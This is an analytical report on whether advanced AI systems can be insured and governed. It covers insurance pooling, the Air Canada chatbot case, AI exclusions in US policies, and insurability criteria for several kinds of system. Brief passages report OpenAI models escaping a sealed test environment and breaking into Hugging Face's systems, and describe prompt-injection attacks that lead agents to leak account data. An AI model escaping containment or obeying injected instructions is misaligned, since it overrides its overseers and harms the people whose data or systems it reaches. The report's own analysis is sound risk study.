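# Insurability and governability as market requirements for advanced AI systems

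## How insurance works and how an AI loss reaches an insurer

Buyers, insurers and public bodies may come to demand that advanced AI systems be insurable and governable. Insurability is the degree to which private insurers can cover a risk at a price and limit that insurer and buyer both accept. Governability is the degree to which the people responsible for a system can see what it does, constrain it, correct it and stop it, and can show outsiders that they can. Both depend on verification, which means checking a claim about a system or its operator against evidence other than the claimant's word.

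*Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) criticised legal scholars for debating at length who should be liable for harm from AI while ignoring the insurers who would end up paying, and who could influence how AI businesses behave through the conditions they attach to cover. Since then, a small industry has developed to insure and certify AI systems, along with the claim that companies whose systems outsiders can check will do better in the market than rivals that lack this advantage.

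### Pooling, capital and limits

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the insurance premium, and in return promises to pay for a loss that may or may not happen. Anderson and Brown (2005), in *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries (the people who calculate insurance prices), work through a car owner's year. The owner has an 80% chance of no accident, a 10% chance of a repair costing 500, an 8% chance of one costing 5,000 and a 2% chance of losing a car worth 15,000. The expected loss is each amount multiplied by its probability and added up:

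0.10 × 500 + 0.08 × 5,000 + 0.02 × 15,000 = 750

No owner pays exactly the expected loss of 750 in a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically are from the average, is 2,442, more than three times as large.

If 100 such owners form a pool, their expected losses add up to 75,000 a year. The standard deviation of the total is only 24,418, or ten times one owner's 2,442, because one owner's bad year coincides with another's good one. The ratio of the standard deviation to the expected loss therefore falls from 3.26 for one owner to 0.326 for the pool. In general, with n independent policyholders, the expected total grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. An insurer that charges each owner 975, the expected loss plus 30%, has 22,500 a year beyond expected claims to cover its expenses and above-average claims.

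Some years will be worse than that, so insurers hold capital, which is money beyond what they expect to pay out. European Union rules require an insurer to be able to absorb unexpected losses over one year with 99.5% confidence, according to *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. Roughly, the insurer must survive all but the worst year in 200. For the 100 car owners, a bell-curve approximation puts claims in such a year at about 138,000, which is 63,000 above the average, or about 630 of capital per policy. The true figure is a little higher because the bell curve understates the chance of several cars being wrecked in one year. With 10,000 owners, the capital per policy would be about 63. Investors expect a return on that capital, and policyholders pay for it, so a risk that pools well is cheaper to insure than one with the same average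 claims that doesn't.

All of this depends on the losses being independent. Anderson and Brown give the counterexample of an insurer that covers every shop in one district against fire, where a single blaze can spread from shop to shop. This is an example of accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces losses on many policies at once.

Insurers have other ways to contain a risk. A deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the policyholder. A limit is the most the insurer will pay under a policy. If the car insurer applies a deductible of 500 and pays no more than 12,500 on any claim, its expected payments for the pool fall from 75,000 to 61,000 and the standard deviation falls from 24,418 to 20,911. The car owners bear the losses the insurer no longer covers. An insurer can also buy reinsurance, which passes part of its risk to another company and lets the insurer write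 larger policies than its own capital would support.

First-party insurance pays for damage to the policyholder's own business, such as when an AI system deletes its database. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder harms somebody else and owes them compensation, and it usually covers legal fees too. Lior points out that businesses have no reason to buy liability insurance unless legal rules make them liable.

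### Two ways a pool goes wrong

Before offering cover, an insurer judges the risk and decides whether to take it and on what terms. This is called underwriting, and it is hard when the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer does.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a seller of AI insurance and certification, describes two AI voice systems that give customers financial advice. They look alike from outside, but one has robust filters on its answers and people supervising it, and the other has neither. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the careful firm can expect losses of 2,000 a year and the careless one 10,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge each about 6,000 to break even. The careful firm may well go without insurance, since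 the price is three times its expected loss. The insurer then has one customer, who pays 6,000 and has expected losses of 10,000. When an insurer cannot tell customers apart, the riskiest are the keenest to buy, which is called adverse selection.

Survey data show some sign of this. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, surveyed 600 people with a say in their firms' insurance across the six largest insurance markets. Firms that used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) more often, or that had suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for cover. The finding is only suggestive, because heavy users have more to insure, and an insurer that can see how heavily a firm uses AI can charge it more. The problem arises when insurers cannot see these differences between firms.

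Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A retailer might pay an employee to read a sample of its chatbot's conversations every week and correct mistakes. Once a policy covers those mistakes, the weekly check looks like an expense with no return. Deductibles are one remedy because they leave the firm with part of each loss. Jia and colleagues suggest others for AI, including compulsory model audits and reporting duties as terms of the policy. These help only if the insurer can check whether the firm complies.

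### From the chatbot to the claim

An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches the public. A model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a general-purpose model. A product developer, such as the legal software company Harvey (an example from Trout and colleagues), builds a more specialized product on top of it. A deployer, perhaps a bank or a law firm, then uses the product in its own business. The person harmed is often the deployer's customer, who may never have heard of the other two companies.

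The best-known case, a small one, began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares shortly after his grandmother died. According to its answer, travellers could claim the reduced fare after flying, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, published on another page of the website, excluded claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week, but did not get it.

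The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, then decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He ordered Air Canada to pay CAD 812.02, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees.

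The loss therefore moved from the customer to the deployer, and it is unknown whether it went any further. The decision names no supplier, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it was. The false rule may have been a hallucination (a confident invention by an AI model), as Trout and colleagues and many others describe it, but the tribunal did not find this, and an outdated script could have produced the same sentence. An underwriter would want to know which it was, because rewriting a script would fix the error, whereas a model that invents rules may invent another.

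Suppose Air Canada had bought the chatbot from a product developer, who had built it on another company's model. The airline could try to recover its money from the product developer, and the product developer from the model developer. But according to Jia and colleagues, generative AI models usually come with liability waivers, which leave the loss with the business that serves the customer.

The size of a loss also affects whether it reaches an insurer. A loss of CAD 812 would probably fall below the deductible of any ordinary business policy, so the airline would pay it itself. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many customers. If a thousand passengers had relied on it and each lost what Moffatt lost, the damages alone would have come to about CAD 651,000, and the airline would have checked whether its insurance covered them.

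| Policy | What it is for | How it fits a false refund promise |
|---|---|---|
| Professional liability, or errors and omissions (E&O) | Mistakes in the services a business provides | The nearest fit, if the policy's wording takes in a website's answers about fares |
| Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage and certain personal injuries | Poor, since the customer lost only money |
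| Cyber | Data breaches and security failures | Poor under most wordings, since nobody attacked the chatbot |
| The supplier's own E&O policy | Mistakes in the technology it sells | Possible, but the contract may cap what the airline can recover |
| Dedicated AI policy | AI failures that the policy names | Depends on what the policy requires before the insurer pays |

Which insurance policy covers an AI loss can depend on how the injury happens. An article in the National Law Review imagines an AI note-taker that inserts a false detail into a patient's record. The doctor doesn't notice, and the patient is misdiagnosed and dies. That is an ordinary malpractice claim under the doctor's professional liability policy. If the false note automatically triggers a prescription without a doctor's involvement, it is less clear that anyone has made a professional error of the kind the policy covers.

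Most of these policies are older than the technology. If a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay for a loss it didn't consider when setting the price. This is called silent cover. General policies covered computer attacks in the same way for years because they didn't exclude them. Trout and colleagues classed more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions with little human direction) as silent as of March 2026. In the Geneva Association's survey, over 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing insurance already covered generative AI risks. Some of them may be wrong, or may soon be, because insurers have begun to add exclusions, which remove particular kinds of loss from cover.

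Unlike silent cover, affirmative cover names AI losses in the policy, and the insurer prices them. The payout may still be small. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article posted on the website of the insurance start-up Armilla, quotes a broker, Preet Gill, on technology E&O policies that already include AI. Such a policy with a $5 million limit might pay no more than $25,000 for AI liabilities.

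Armilla's own product, backed by several insurers at Lloyd's of London, is a dedicated policy with an unusual condition. It covers a loss from a system's mistake only if the system has become worse since the insurer assessed it, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85%. Armilla said that the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if that condition had been met. If the chatbot had always been wrong 5% of the time, the policy would not have covered its wrong answer to Moffatt, though the airline would have owed the passenger just as much.

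### The argument for a competitive advantage

A policy like Armilla's requires somebody to measure the chatbot when the policy starts and again after a loss. *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025), from techUK, a trade body for British technology companies, argues that a system that is easy to measure is therefore worth more, because good evidence about its safety lowers the insurance premium and makes gathering that evidence "an economic advantage". The full argument has five premises.

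1. Customers, financiers or the law make insurance or outside oversight a condition of using AI. The model is aviation, where, as Trout and colleagues note, financiers will not lease aircraft to an airline that lacks adequate insurance.
2. Insurers and supervisors can do their work only on systems they can judge. An insurer that cannot estimate how often a system fails has to refuse cover, or else guess.
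3. Outsiders can verify the properties that matter, such as how often the system errs and whether its operator can stop it.
4. Verified differences between systems bring cheaper cover, better terms or access to customers who would otherwise say no.
5. The gain exceeds the cost of making the system open to checks and of paying someone to carry them out.

Therefore verifiable systems have a competitive advantage. The gain in the fifth premise, called the verification advantage, is the higher price, extra sales or cheaper insurance that a seller gets because outsiders can check its system. The company that pays for verification may not be the one that gains from it. A product developer may pay for the tests while the deployer saves on its insurance premium. The developer then profits only if the deployer pays more for the product, or buys it when it would otherwise have bought another.

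## Whether the market requires insurance for AI

The first premise of the argument is that customers, financiers or the law make insurance or outside oversight a condition of using AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further on insurance in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), saying that many and perhaps most American businesses are in effect prohibited from doing what they cannot insure. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed private verifiers of AI, sponsored the study, which recommends that governments license such verifiers.

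CSIS opens with the 2012 sanctions on Iranian oil, when the United States and its European allies cut off ships carrying Iranian crude from the insurance that pays for spills, collisions and damage to ports. Nearly all major oil terminals turn away ships without this insurance, so tankers could not unload Iranian oil and stopped collecting it. Iran's exports fell sharply as a result.

Whether the market requires insurance for AI depends on who can turn away a business that uses AI without it. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, a customer could require it in a contract, and a lender or investor could refuse to fund a business that lacks it. Buyers might only prefer an insured supplier, in which case an uninsured one can still win their business with a lower price.

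### Law, contracts, investors and buyers

Some laws that require insurance for an activity also apply when AI performs it. Compulsory motor insurance, for example, applies to driverless cars. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has proposed that governments go further and make AI companies buy liability insurance, as operators of nuclear plants must. He expects that compulsory cover, and the checks insurers would make before selling it, would force developers to invest in safety.

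The law can also create demand for insurance by making somebody liable. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, Vietnam's AI law requires a business that deploys a high-risk AI system to compensate anyone the system injures, even if the business managed it properly. The business can seek the money back from the developer if their contract allows this. Such a business has a good reason to buy insurance, though one with enough money could pay claims itself. The pressure has eased in Europe, where the European Commission proposed EU-wide AI liability rules in 2022 but formally withdrew them in 2025.

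An insurance requirement is more likely to appear in a contract. CSIS notes that business customers routinely refuse to work with suppliers who cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. But a supplier can meet a requirement for general liability insurance without having AI cover. For example, a marketing agency whose general liability policy now excludes generative AI can still show the customer a policy, and the customer may not learn of the gap without reading the exclusions.

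AI developers' contracts usually leave most losses with the customer. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid it in the 12 months before the event. Other developers offer comparable terms. Suppose Air Canada had bought its chatbot on such terms for CAD 5,000 a month, and the chatbot had misled a thousand passengers as it misled Jake Moffatt. The airline would have owed CAD 651,000 and could have recovered at most CAD 60,000 from the developer.

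OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers against intellectual property claims, but the cap on liability still applies to losses from injuries, discrimination, defamation and fraud, among others. According to CSIS, even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because they have few developers to choose from. Buyers with so little bargaining power are unlikely to insist that the developer carry insurance for their benefit.

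Investors appear to want the reassurance that insurance offers, but they do not appear to require it. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that insurers are selling specialty policies to the major AI companies to reassure regulators and investors. Even a policy far smaller than the potential loss shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to bear some of it. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, which sells such policies, told the newspaper that the planned stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic were drawing attention to gaps in their insurance. But the two companies plan to list despite those gaps, whereas an airline cannot lease an aircraft without adequate insurance.

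Most of the evidence on buyers is about the insurance they want for themselves. In the Geneva Association's February 2025 survey, over 90% of respondents said they needed insurance against generative AI risks. Over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% on top of their firm's current insurance costs for it, or at least $20,000 extra for a firm that spends $200,000 a year. Jia and colleagues call this willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise interpreting it cautiously, though they take it as a strong sign of demand. Respondents committed no money by saying yes, and many thought they already had this cover.

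The sample also leaves out the businesses that would matter most to CSIS's claim. Respondents' organisations had to be using generative AI already and to have bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. This excluded any firm that had avoided AI because it could not get insurance for it. Asked what made generative AI hard to adopt, 36.5% of respondents chose a shortage of skilled people and 34.2% chose poor or inaccessible data, but lack of insurance was not among the listed answers. For the premise to hold, businesses must also refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, which is different from wanting insurance for themselves.

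### Insurers' withdrawal from AI losses

Buyers say they want more cover, but American insurers have been preparing to offer less in their ordinary policies. Before an exclusion costs a policyholder anything, somebody has to draft the wording, an insurer has to file it with state regulators, the regulators have to approve it, and the insurer has to add it to a policy, usually at renewal. Then a claim has to arise, and a court may have to decide whether the exclusion applies. Most published figures count filings and approvals.

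Much of the wording in insurance policies comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* (2026) cites an estimate that these forms are the basis for about 82% of American property and casualty policies. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote its own broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which protects a company's executives against claims over how they ran it.

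| Exclusion | Policies it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold or work finished | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
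| W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary liability | Claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI |

The phrase "arising out of" is broad. The National Law Review explains that an insurer does not necessarily have to show that AI was the only cause of a loss, and that the dispute may be over whether AI and the loss were connected closely enough. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a building contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

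Berkley's exclusion is broader still, because an allegation of AI use is enough to trigger it. Its definition of AI, which Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) reproduces, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That could describe a bank's fraud filter as well as a chatbot. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, adds that policyholders can ask courts to interpret exclusions narrowly and to insist on clear wording.

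The ISO exclusions would have made little difference to Air Canada, since a general liability policy was unlikely to pay Moffatt's claim anyway. Berkley's exclusion would have mattered more because it is for policies such as errors and omissions (E&O), the closest fit for that claim. Its wording would have allowed an insurer to refuse to pay if Moffatt had merely alleged that the chatbot used AI, whether or not it did.

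More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to use AI exclusions, most of them with the ISO forms, according to CSIS. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. Approved insurers can choose whether to use an exclusion. American International Group (AIG), which is included in these counts, has said it has no current plans to use its own. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, a common practice in the industry. Fewer insurers have therefore decided to stop covering AI than have filed to use exclusions.

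Rosanes reports a more detailed count by Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 (58%) were already in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. Even these figures count filings, not the policies that carry an exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told the Insurance Journal (2026) in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. There was also no leading court case yet on how judges would interpret the forms.

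CSIS also reproduces a table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance. Of its 112 cells, 90 are marked "excluded". CSIS treats these as evidence that insurers are withdrawing from AI risks, but a business needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. An employment policy, for example, would not normally pay for patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved. The table shows that cover is still available for injuries under general and product liability policies, for privacy breaches under cyber policies, and for discriminatory hiring tools under employment policies.

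AI has so far produced more lawsuits than insurance claims. Testudo, which sells AI insurance, found that the cumulative number of American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a small base. A lawyer for policyholders told the Insurance Journal that most AI cases so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. The lawyer's list did not include ordinary injuries and damage, which general liability policies mainly cover. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, as saying there had been "very limited claim activity to date".

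Marsh's insurance brokerage, which negotiates with insurers on behalf of businesses, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage, argues that AI is often part of the chain of causes behind a familiar kind of loss, and that insurers cannot separate it out without creating disputes and gaps in coverage. An insurer may also charge extra to cover what its rivals exclude.

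Studer's letter acknowledged that the autonomous decisions of AI agents may create "genuinely novel exposures". Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was considering exclusions for agents, and it was still weighing them in October. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS points out that some cyber and technology policies may not cover such an intrusion if they define a "user" as an employee or contractor.

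### AI's growth without dedicated cover

If CSIS is right, we would expect businesses to hold back from AI they cannot insure, but there is little sign of this so far. In McKinsey surveys cited by Jia and colleagues, the share of organisations using generative AI in at least one part of their business rose from 33% in 2023 to 71% in 2025. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey figure of 88% for regular use of any kind of AI.

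These figures are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because many of those businesses had silent cover. CSIS accepts that today's ordinary policies generally cover AI. It predicts what will happen when insurers add exclusions to those policies at renewal, so adoption before then cannot refute its claim.

The largest developers are a better test of whether the market requires insurance, because they already lack the cover they want. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that they were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks was reportedly capped at $300 million in 2025. These companies have still grown at what the newspaper called a phenomenal rate. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet. AI data centres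 are much easier to insure than the behaviour of the models inside them. Insurers are competing to cover the data centres, which the broker Aon called "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity".

A company that can absorb a loss has less need to insure against it. The Wall Street Journal article notes that the biggest developers could pay for many liabilities, but an incident causing widespread harm could exhaust their resources. The people harmed would then bear the remaining losses. This risk is a reason for a government to require insurance, as Bengio proposes, but it does not force a developer to stop while no such law exists.

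American insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that concerns about the insurability of AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, which would be too slow for AI. Insurers already sell some replacement cover. PYMNTS reports standalone policies with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

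The argument depends on the market requiring insurance for AI, but the evidence shows only that many businesses want it. They seldom appear to need this insurance to buy, sell or use AI. That would change if exclusions became common at renewal and customers began to ask suppliers specifically for proof of AI cover. An exclusion can also deter a firm from using AI only if the firm knows about it, and many firms believe they are covered.

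### Small firms and regulated professions

Small firms have the least money to absorb a loss and the least power to renegotiate a developer's terms, but they are less willing than larger firms to pay extra for AI cover. In the Geneva Association's survey, fewer than 40% of the smallest firms would pay at least 10% more for it, compared with over 70% of medium-sized and large ones. Jia and colleagues suggest that small firms are more sensitive to cost and see themselves as less exposed. If cover is unavailable, firms with that attitude are more likely to use AI uninsured than to give it up.

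American building contractors show how this could happen. About 97% of the exclusion records that Trades Coverage found were for kinds of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. It found no standalone replacement for contractors from "admitted" (state-licensed) insurers. Surveys by the software company ServiceTitan found that the share of commercial contractors reporting a measurable business benefit from AI rose from 17% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Some of these firms may not know about the exclusions, and others may not have one in their policy yet. Rosanes notes that large construction companies employ risk managers to watch for such changes, whereas a small contractor depends on its broker.

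An exclusion could have a more direct effect in medicine or law, where a regulator or employer may require practitioners to hold professional liability insurance. A practitioner whose policy excluded AI might have to choose between using it and keeping the job. Utah is an early case of a regulator deciding what to require when AI takes over part of a professional's work. The state has allowed the company Doctronic to run an AI service that renews prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. After that, the system can process renewals on its own, and the company checks a random 10%. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy covering the AI, according to Fortune (2026).

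Utah's terms for Doctronic emphasize supervision more than insurance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to have adequate financial resources and to protect the state's AI office and licensing division against claims arising from the company's work. It also preserves patients' right to sue, but none of its ten sections requires an insurance policy. The agreement does require monthly reports, including how often doctors agreed with the AI's decisions, and it allows the AI office to end the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

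## What makes an AI system insurable

A business can buy AI insurance only if an insurer is willing to sell it. Insurers have long judged unfamiliar risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The first five concern the losses, the next two the insurance market, and the last two public policy and law.

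| Criterion | What it requires | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, at a fairly predictable rate | Customers who could choose when to have a loss would buy cover just before it |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | One disaster could otherwise leave it unable to pay anybody |
| Average loss amount | A typical loss is moderate | If each loss is huge, a few extra claims ruin the year |
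| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to study, across many similar customers | Without them the insurer can neither estimate the rate nor build a pool |
| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Hidden differences lead to adverse selection and moral hazard |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers claims and costs, and customers can afford it | Otherwise the insurer loses money or finds no buyers |
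| Acceptable coverage limits | The limit is high enough to be worth buying | A low limit leaves the buyer with the loss it feared most |
| Consistency with public policy | Cover does not conflict with society's values | A policy that paid for deliberate defamation would encourage it |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is settled enough to define it | An insurer cannot easily price a liability whose rules are still changing |

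Few risks do well on all nine criteria. An insurer can respond to a weakness by charging more or lowering the limit before it refuses cover.

Jia and colleagues rated generative AI on each criterion for the Geneva Association, using a three-step scale from minimal challenges to a violation of insurability under traditional insurance models. They rated maximum possible loss, average loss amount and information asymmetry as violations. For example, faulty AI-written code could disrupt services on a large scale, and a single incident could bring a heavy fine. Insurers also struggle to check how customers manage their AI. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market that CSIS quotes, respondents said insurers cannot always tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

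These ratings are expert judgements, and there were few past claims to check them against. Jia and colleagues call them "inherently subjective" and accept that others might draw the line between a challenge and a violation differently.

The rating for average loss shows the difficulty. CSIS defends it with a list of losses that it attributes to one kind of failure, an AI system confidently producing false content. The smallest is the CAD 812 that Air Canada paid, and the largest is Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But that settlement was about copying books, not false statements. Another item is the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used AI-generated video of its executives. A third, $110 million, is the size of a defamation claim against Google, which is not yet a loss. An insurer would have no reason to average such different items.

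A market can also form despite a poor rating. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) studied 994 cyber losses, applied the same nine criteria and found significant problems. Cyber insurance has since become a multibillion-dollar business. Martin Eling worked on both assessments. The Geneva Association's report compares generative AI to the early years of cyber insurance, when policies were narrow and their limits very low.

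### Insurability threat by threat

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risk into 55 threats and compares each with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It also condenses Berliner's insurability criteria, which it counts as eight, into six. Losses should be random, possible to estimate, independent of each other and limited in size. The insurance should be affordable for the buyer and worthwhile for the insurer, and the loss should not result from an intentional act or moral hazard.

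Leung and colleagues score hallucination as meeting all six criteria, although Jia and colleagues found three violations for generative AI as a whole. The results differ partly because a single threat is easier to define and limit, and partly because the shorter list has no separate criterion for information asymmetry. It includes moral hazard but barely covers adverse selection. Leung and colleagues treat pricing as feasible partly because several insurers offer the cover. That shows insurers are willing to sell it, but their prices could still be wrong.

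The comparison produced 1,430 threat-product pairs, and Leung and colleagues could identify a public position for only 461 of them. In 243 of those (53%), the insurer claimed to cover the threat. In 127 the policy was silent or ambiguous, and in 91 it excluded the threat. The 53% does not measure coverage across the market, because 14 of the 26 products were chosen for covering AI and a threat counted as covered if an insurer's marketing named it. Leung and colleagues did not examine the contracts, and they describe their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

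Coverage varied greatly between products. AIUC's policy appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, while aiSure, from the reinsurer Munich Re, covered 12. No product expressly covered "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not approved.

A companion paper matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the data it processes diverge from its training data, but the records contained no incidents of it. Three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may favour covering drift because they can measure it. The records may also undercount drift, since a slow fall in accuracy rarely makes the news.

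### Three systems, three answers

"AI" is too broad a category for an underwriter. A white paper from the privacy consultancy Privcore takes a similar view. It sorts the harms from generative AI into categories and finds that closely correlated, numerous and expensive harms may fail Berliner's criteria. Applying the criteria to whole systems gives different results for a document-screening model, a voice agent and a general-purpose model.

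A lender might use a narrow model to read mortgage documents and flag missing or inconsistent information. According to CSIS, Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance. Munich Re's aiSure product backs a guarantee that the AI's seller gives to customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller guarantees an error rate of no more than 2% on 100,000 documents a year, and that each error beyond that costs the lender $40. If the rate rises to 3%, the insurer pays for 1,000 extra errors, or $40,000. If the model misread every document, the insurer would pay $3.92 million, unless the policy set a lower limit.

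No criterion fails outright for this system. Information asymmetry would be the main problem if the insurer relied on the seller's figures, but the insurer can run the model on a sample of documents and count the errors. The guarantee would not cover everything that could go wrong. For example, if the model treated applicants from one ethnic group unfairly, it would probably do so repeatedly, and those applicants could sue. Leung and colleagues rate bias as insurable only with controls, because such losses are harder to estimate and less independent of each other.

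Information asymmetry is the criterion that a voice agent answering a bank's customers fails. Callers can ask it anything, so a test on a sample of calls reveals less than a test on a sample of mortgage documents. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine notes in the Geneva Association's report that a general-purpose language model can respond to a wide range of queries even when a business uses it for a specialised task. The risk also depends on how the bank supervises the agent and what it allows the agent to do, and an insurer cannot observe either by calling the agent.

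Losses may also not be random, because attackers can cause them deliberately. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, takes in content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. A voice agent that looks up accounts, listens to callers and sends emails has all three. A caller might trick it into emailing somebody else's account details. Leung and colleagues put the accuracy of filters against such attacks at about 95% for known patterns. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

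A loss like that depends more on how the bank has set up the agent than on luck. The bank could remove one part of the trifecta, for instance by preventing the agent from sending emails to anyone except the account holder. An insurer could make this a condition of cover if it could confirm that the bank complied. It would still have to set a price with little loss history.

A general-purpose frontier model, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic sell, fails the criterion of maximum possible loss. Its developer cannot list all the ways customers will use it. The developer's contracts may cap what customers can recover, but they do not bind a copyright owner or an injured stranger. Many businesses also depend on the same model, which creates accumulation risk. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this risk across policyholders.

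An insurer can cap its payment with a limit, but the developer then keeps the rest of the risk, and the limit may be too low to meet another of Berliner's criteria, acceptable coverage limits. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one settlement. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. They could do this through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company, but CSIS points out that captives add no cover for anyone else.

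The mortgage tool and the voice agent could run on the same frontier model. The model's developer might be unable to insure its worst losses, while the lender buys ample cover for screening errors. Insurability depends on what the system is allowed to do and whose loss the policy covers, as well as on the model.

### Whether an agent's harmful act is an accident

Liability insurers generally refuse to pay for harm that the policyholder caused on purpose. An AI agent complicates this rule because it may carry out a harmful act as a planned step towards a goal without being told to. American general liability policies typically cover an "occurrence", which they define as an accident, and exclude injury that the insured expected or intended. Courts will probably have to decide whether harm from AI counts as an occurrence, according to *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, an article from the law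 firm SDV.

The most natural approach is to look at what people intended. The insured is the company, and the agent is one of its tools, much as the tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website. If a manager tells an agent to defraud customers, the company cannot expect its insurer to pay. If a criminal hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them, the company is a victim, and the loss is accidental from its point of view. The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because OpenAI's models carried it out themselves. But OpenAI had run them in a sealed test environment, which suggests it did not intend them to attack anyone.

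Motor insurers cover delivery firms that know some of their drivers will crash, because nobody knows which journeys will end in a crash. Similarly, if tests show that an agent breaks a rule in one task out of every 1,000, a business that runs a million tasks a year can expect about 1,000 violations without knowing which tasks will produce them. An insurer arguing that the business expected the harm would have a stronger case if the business had already seen the agent cause that particular kind of harm and had left it running unchanged. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, raise the concern that insurance could inadvertently enable reckless AI use, and covering a known, uncorrected fault would do so.

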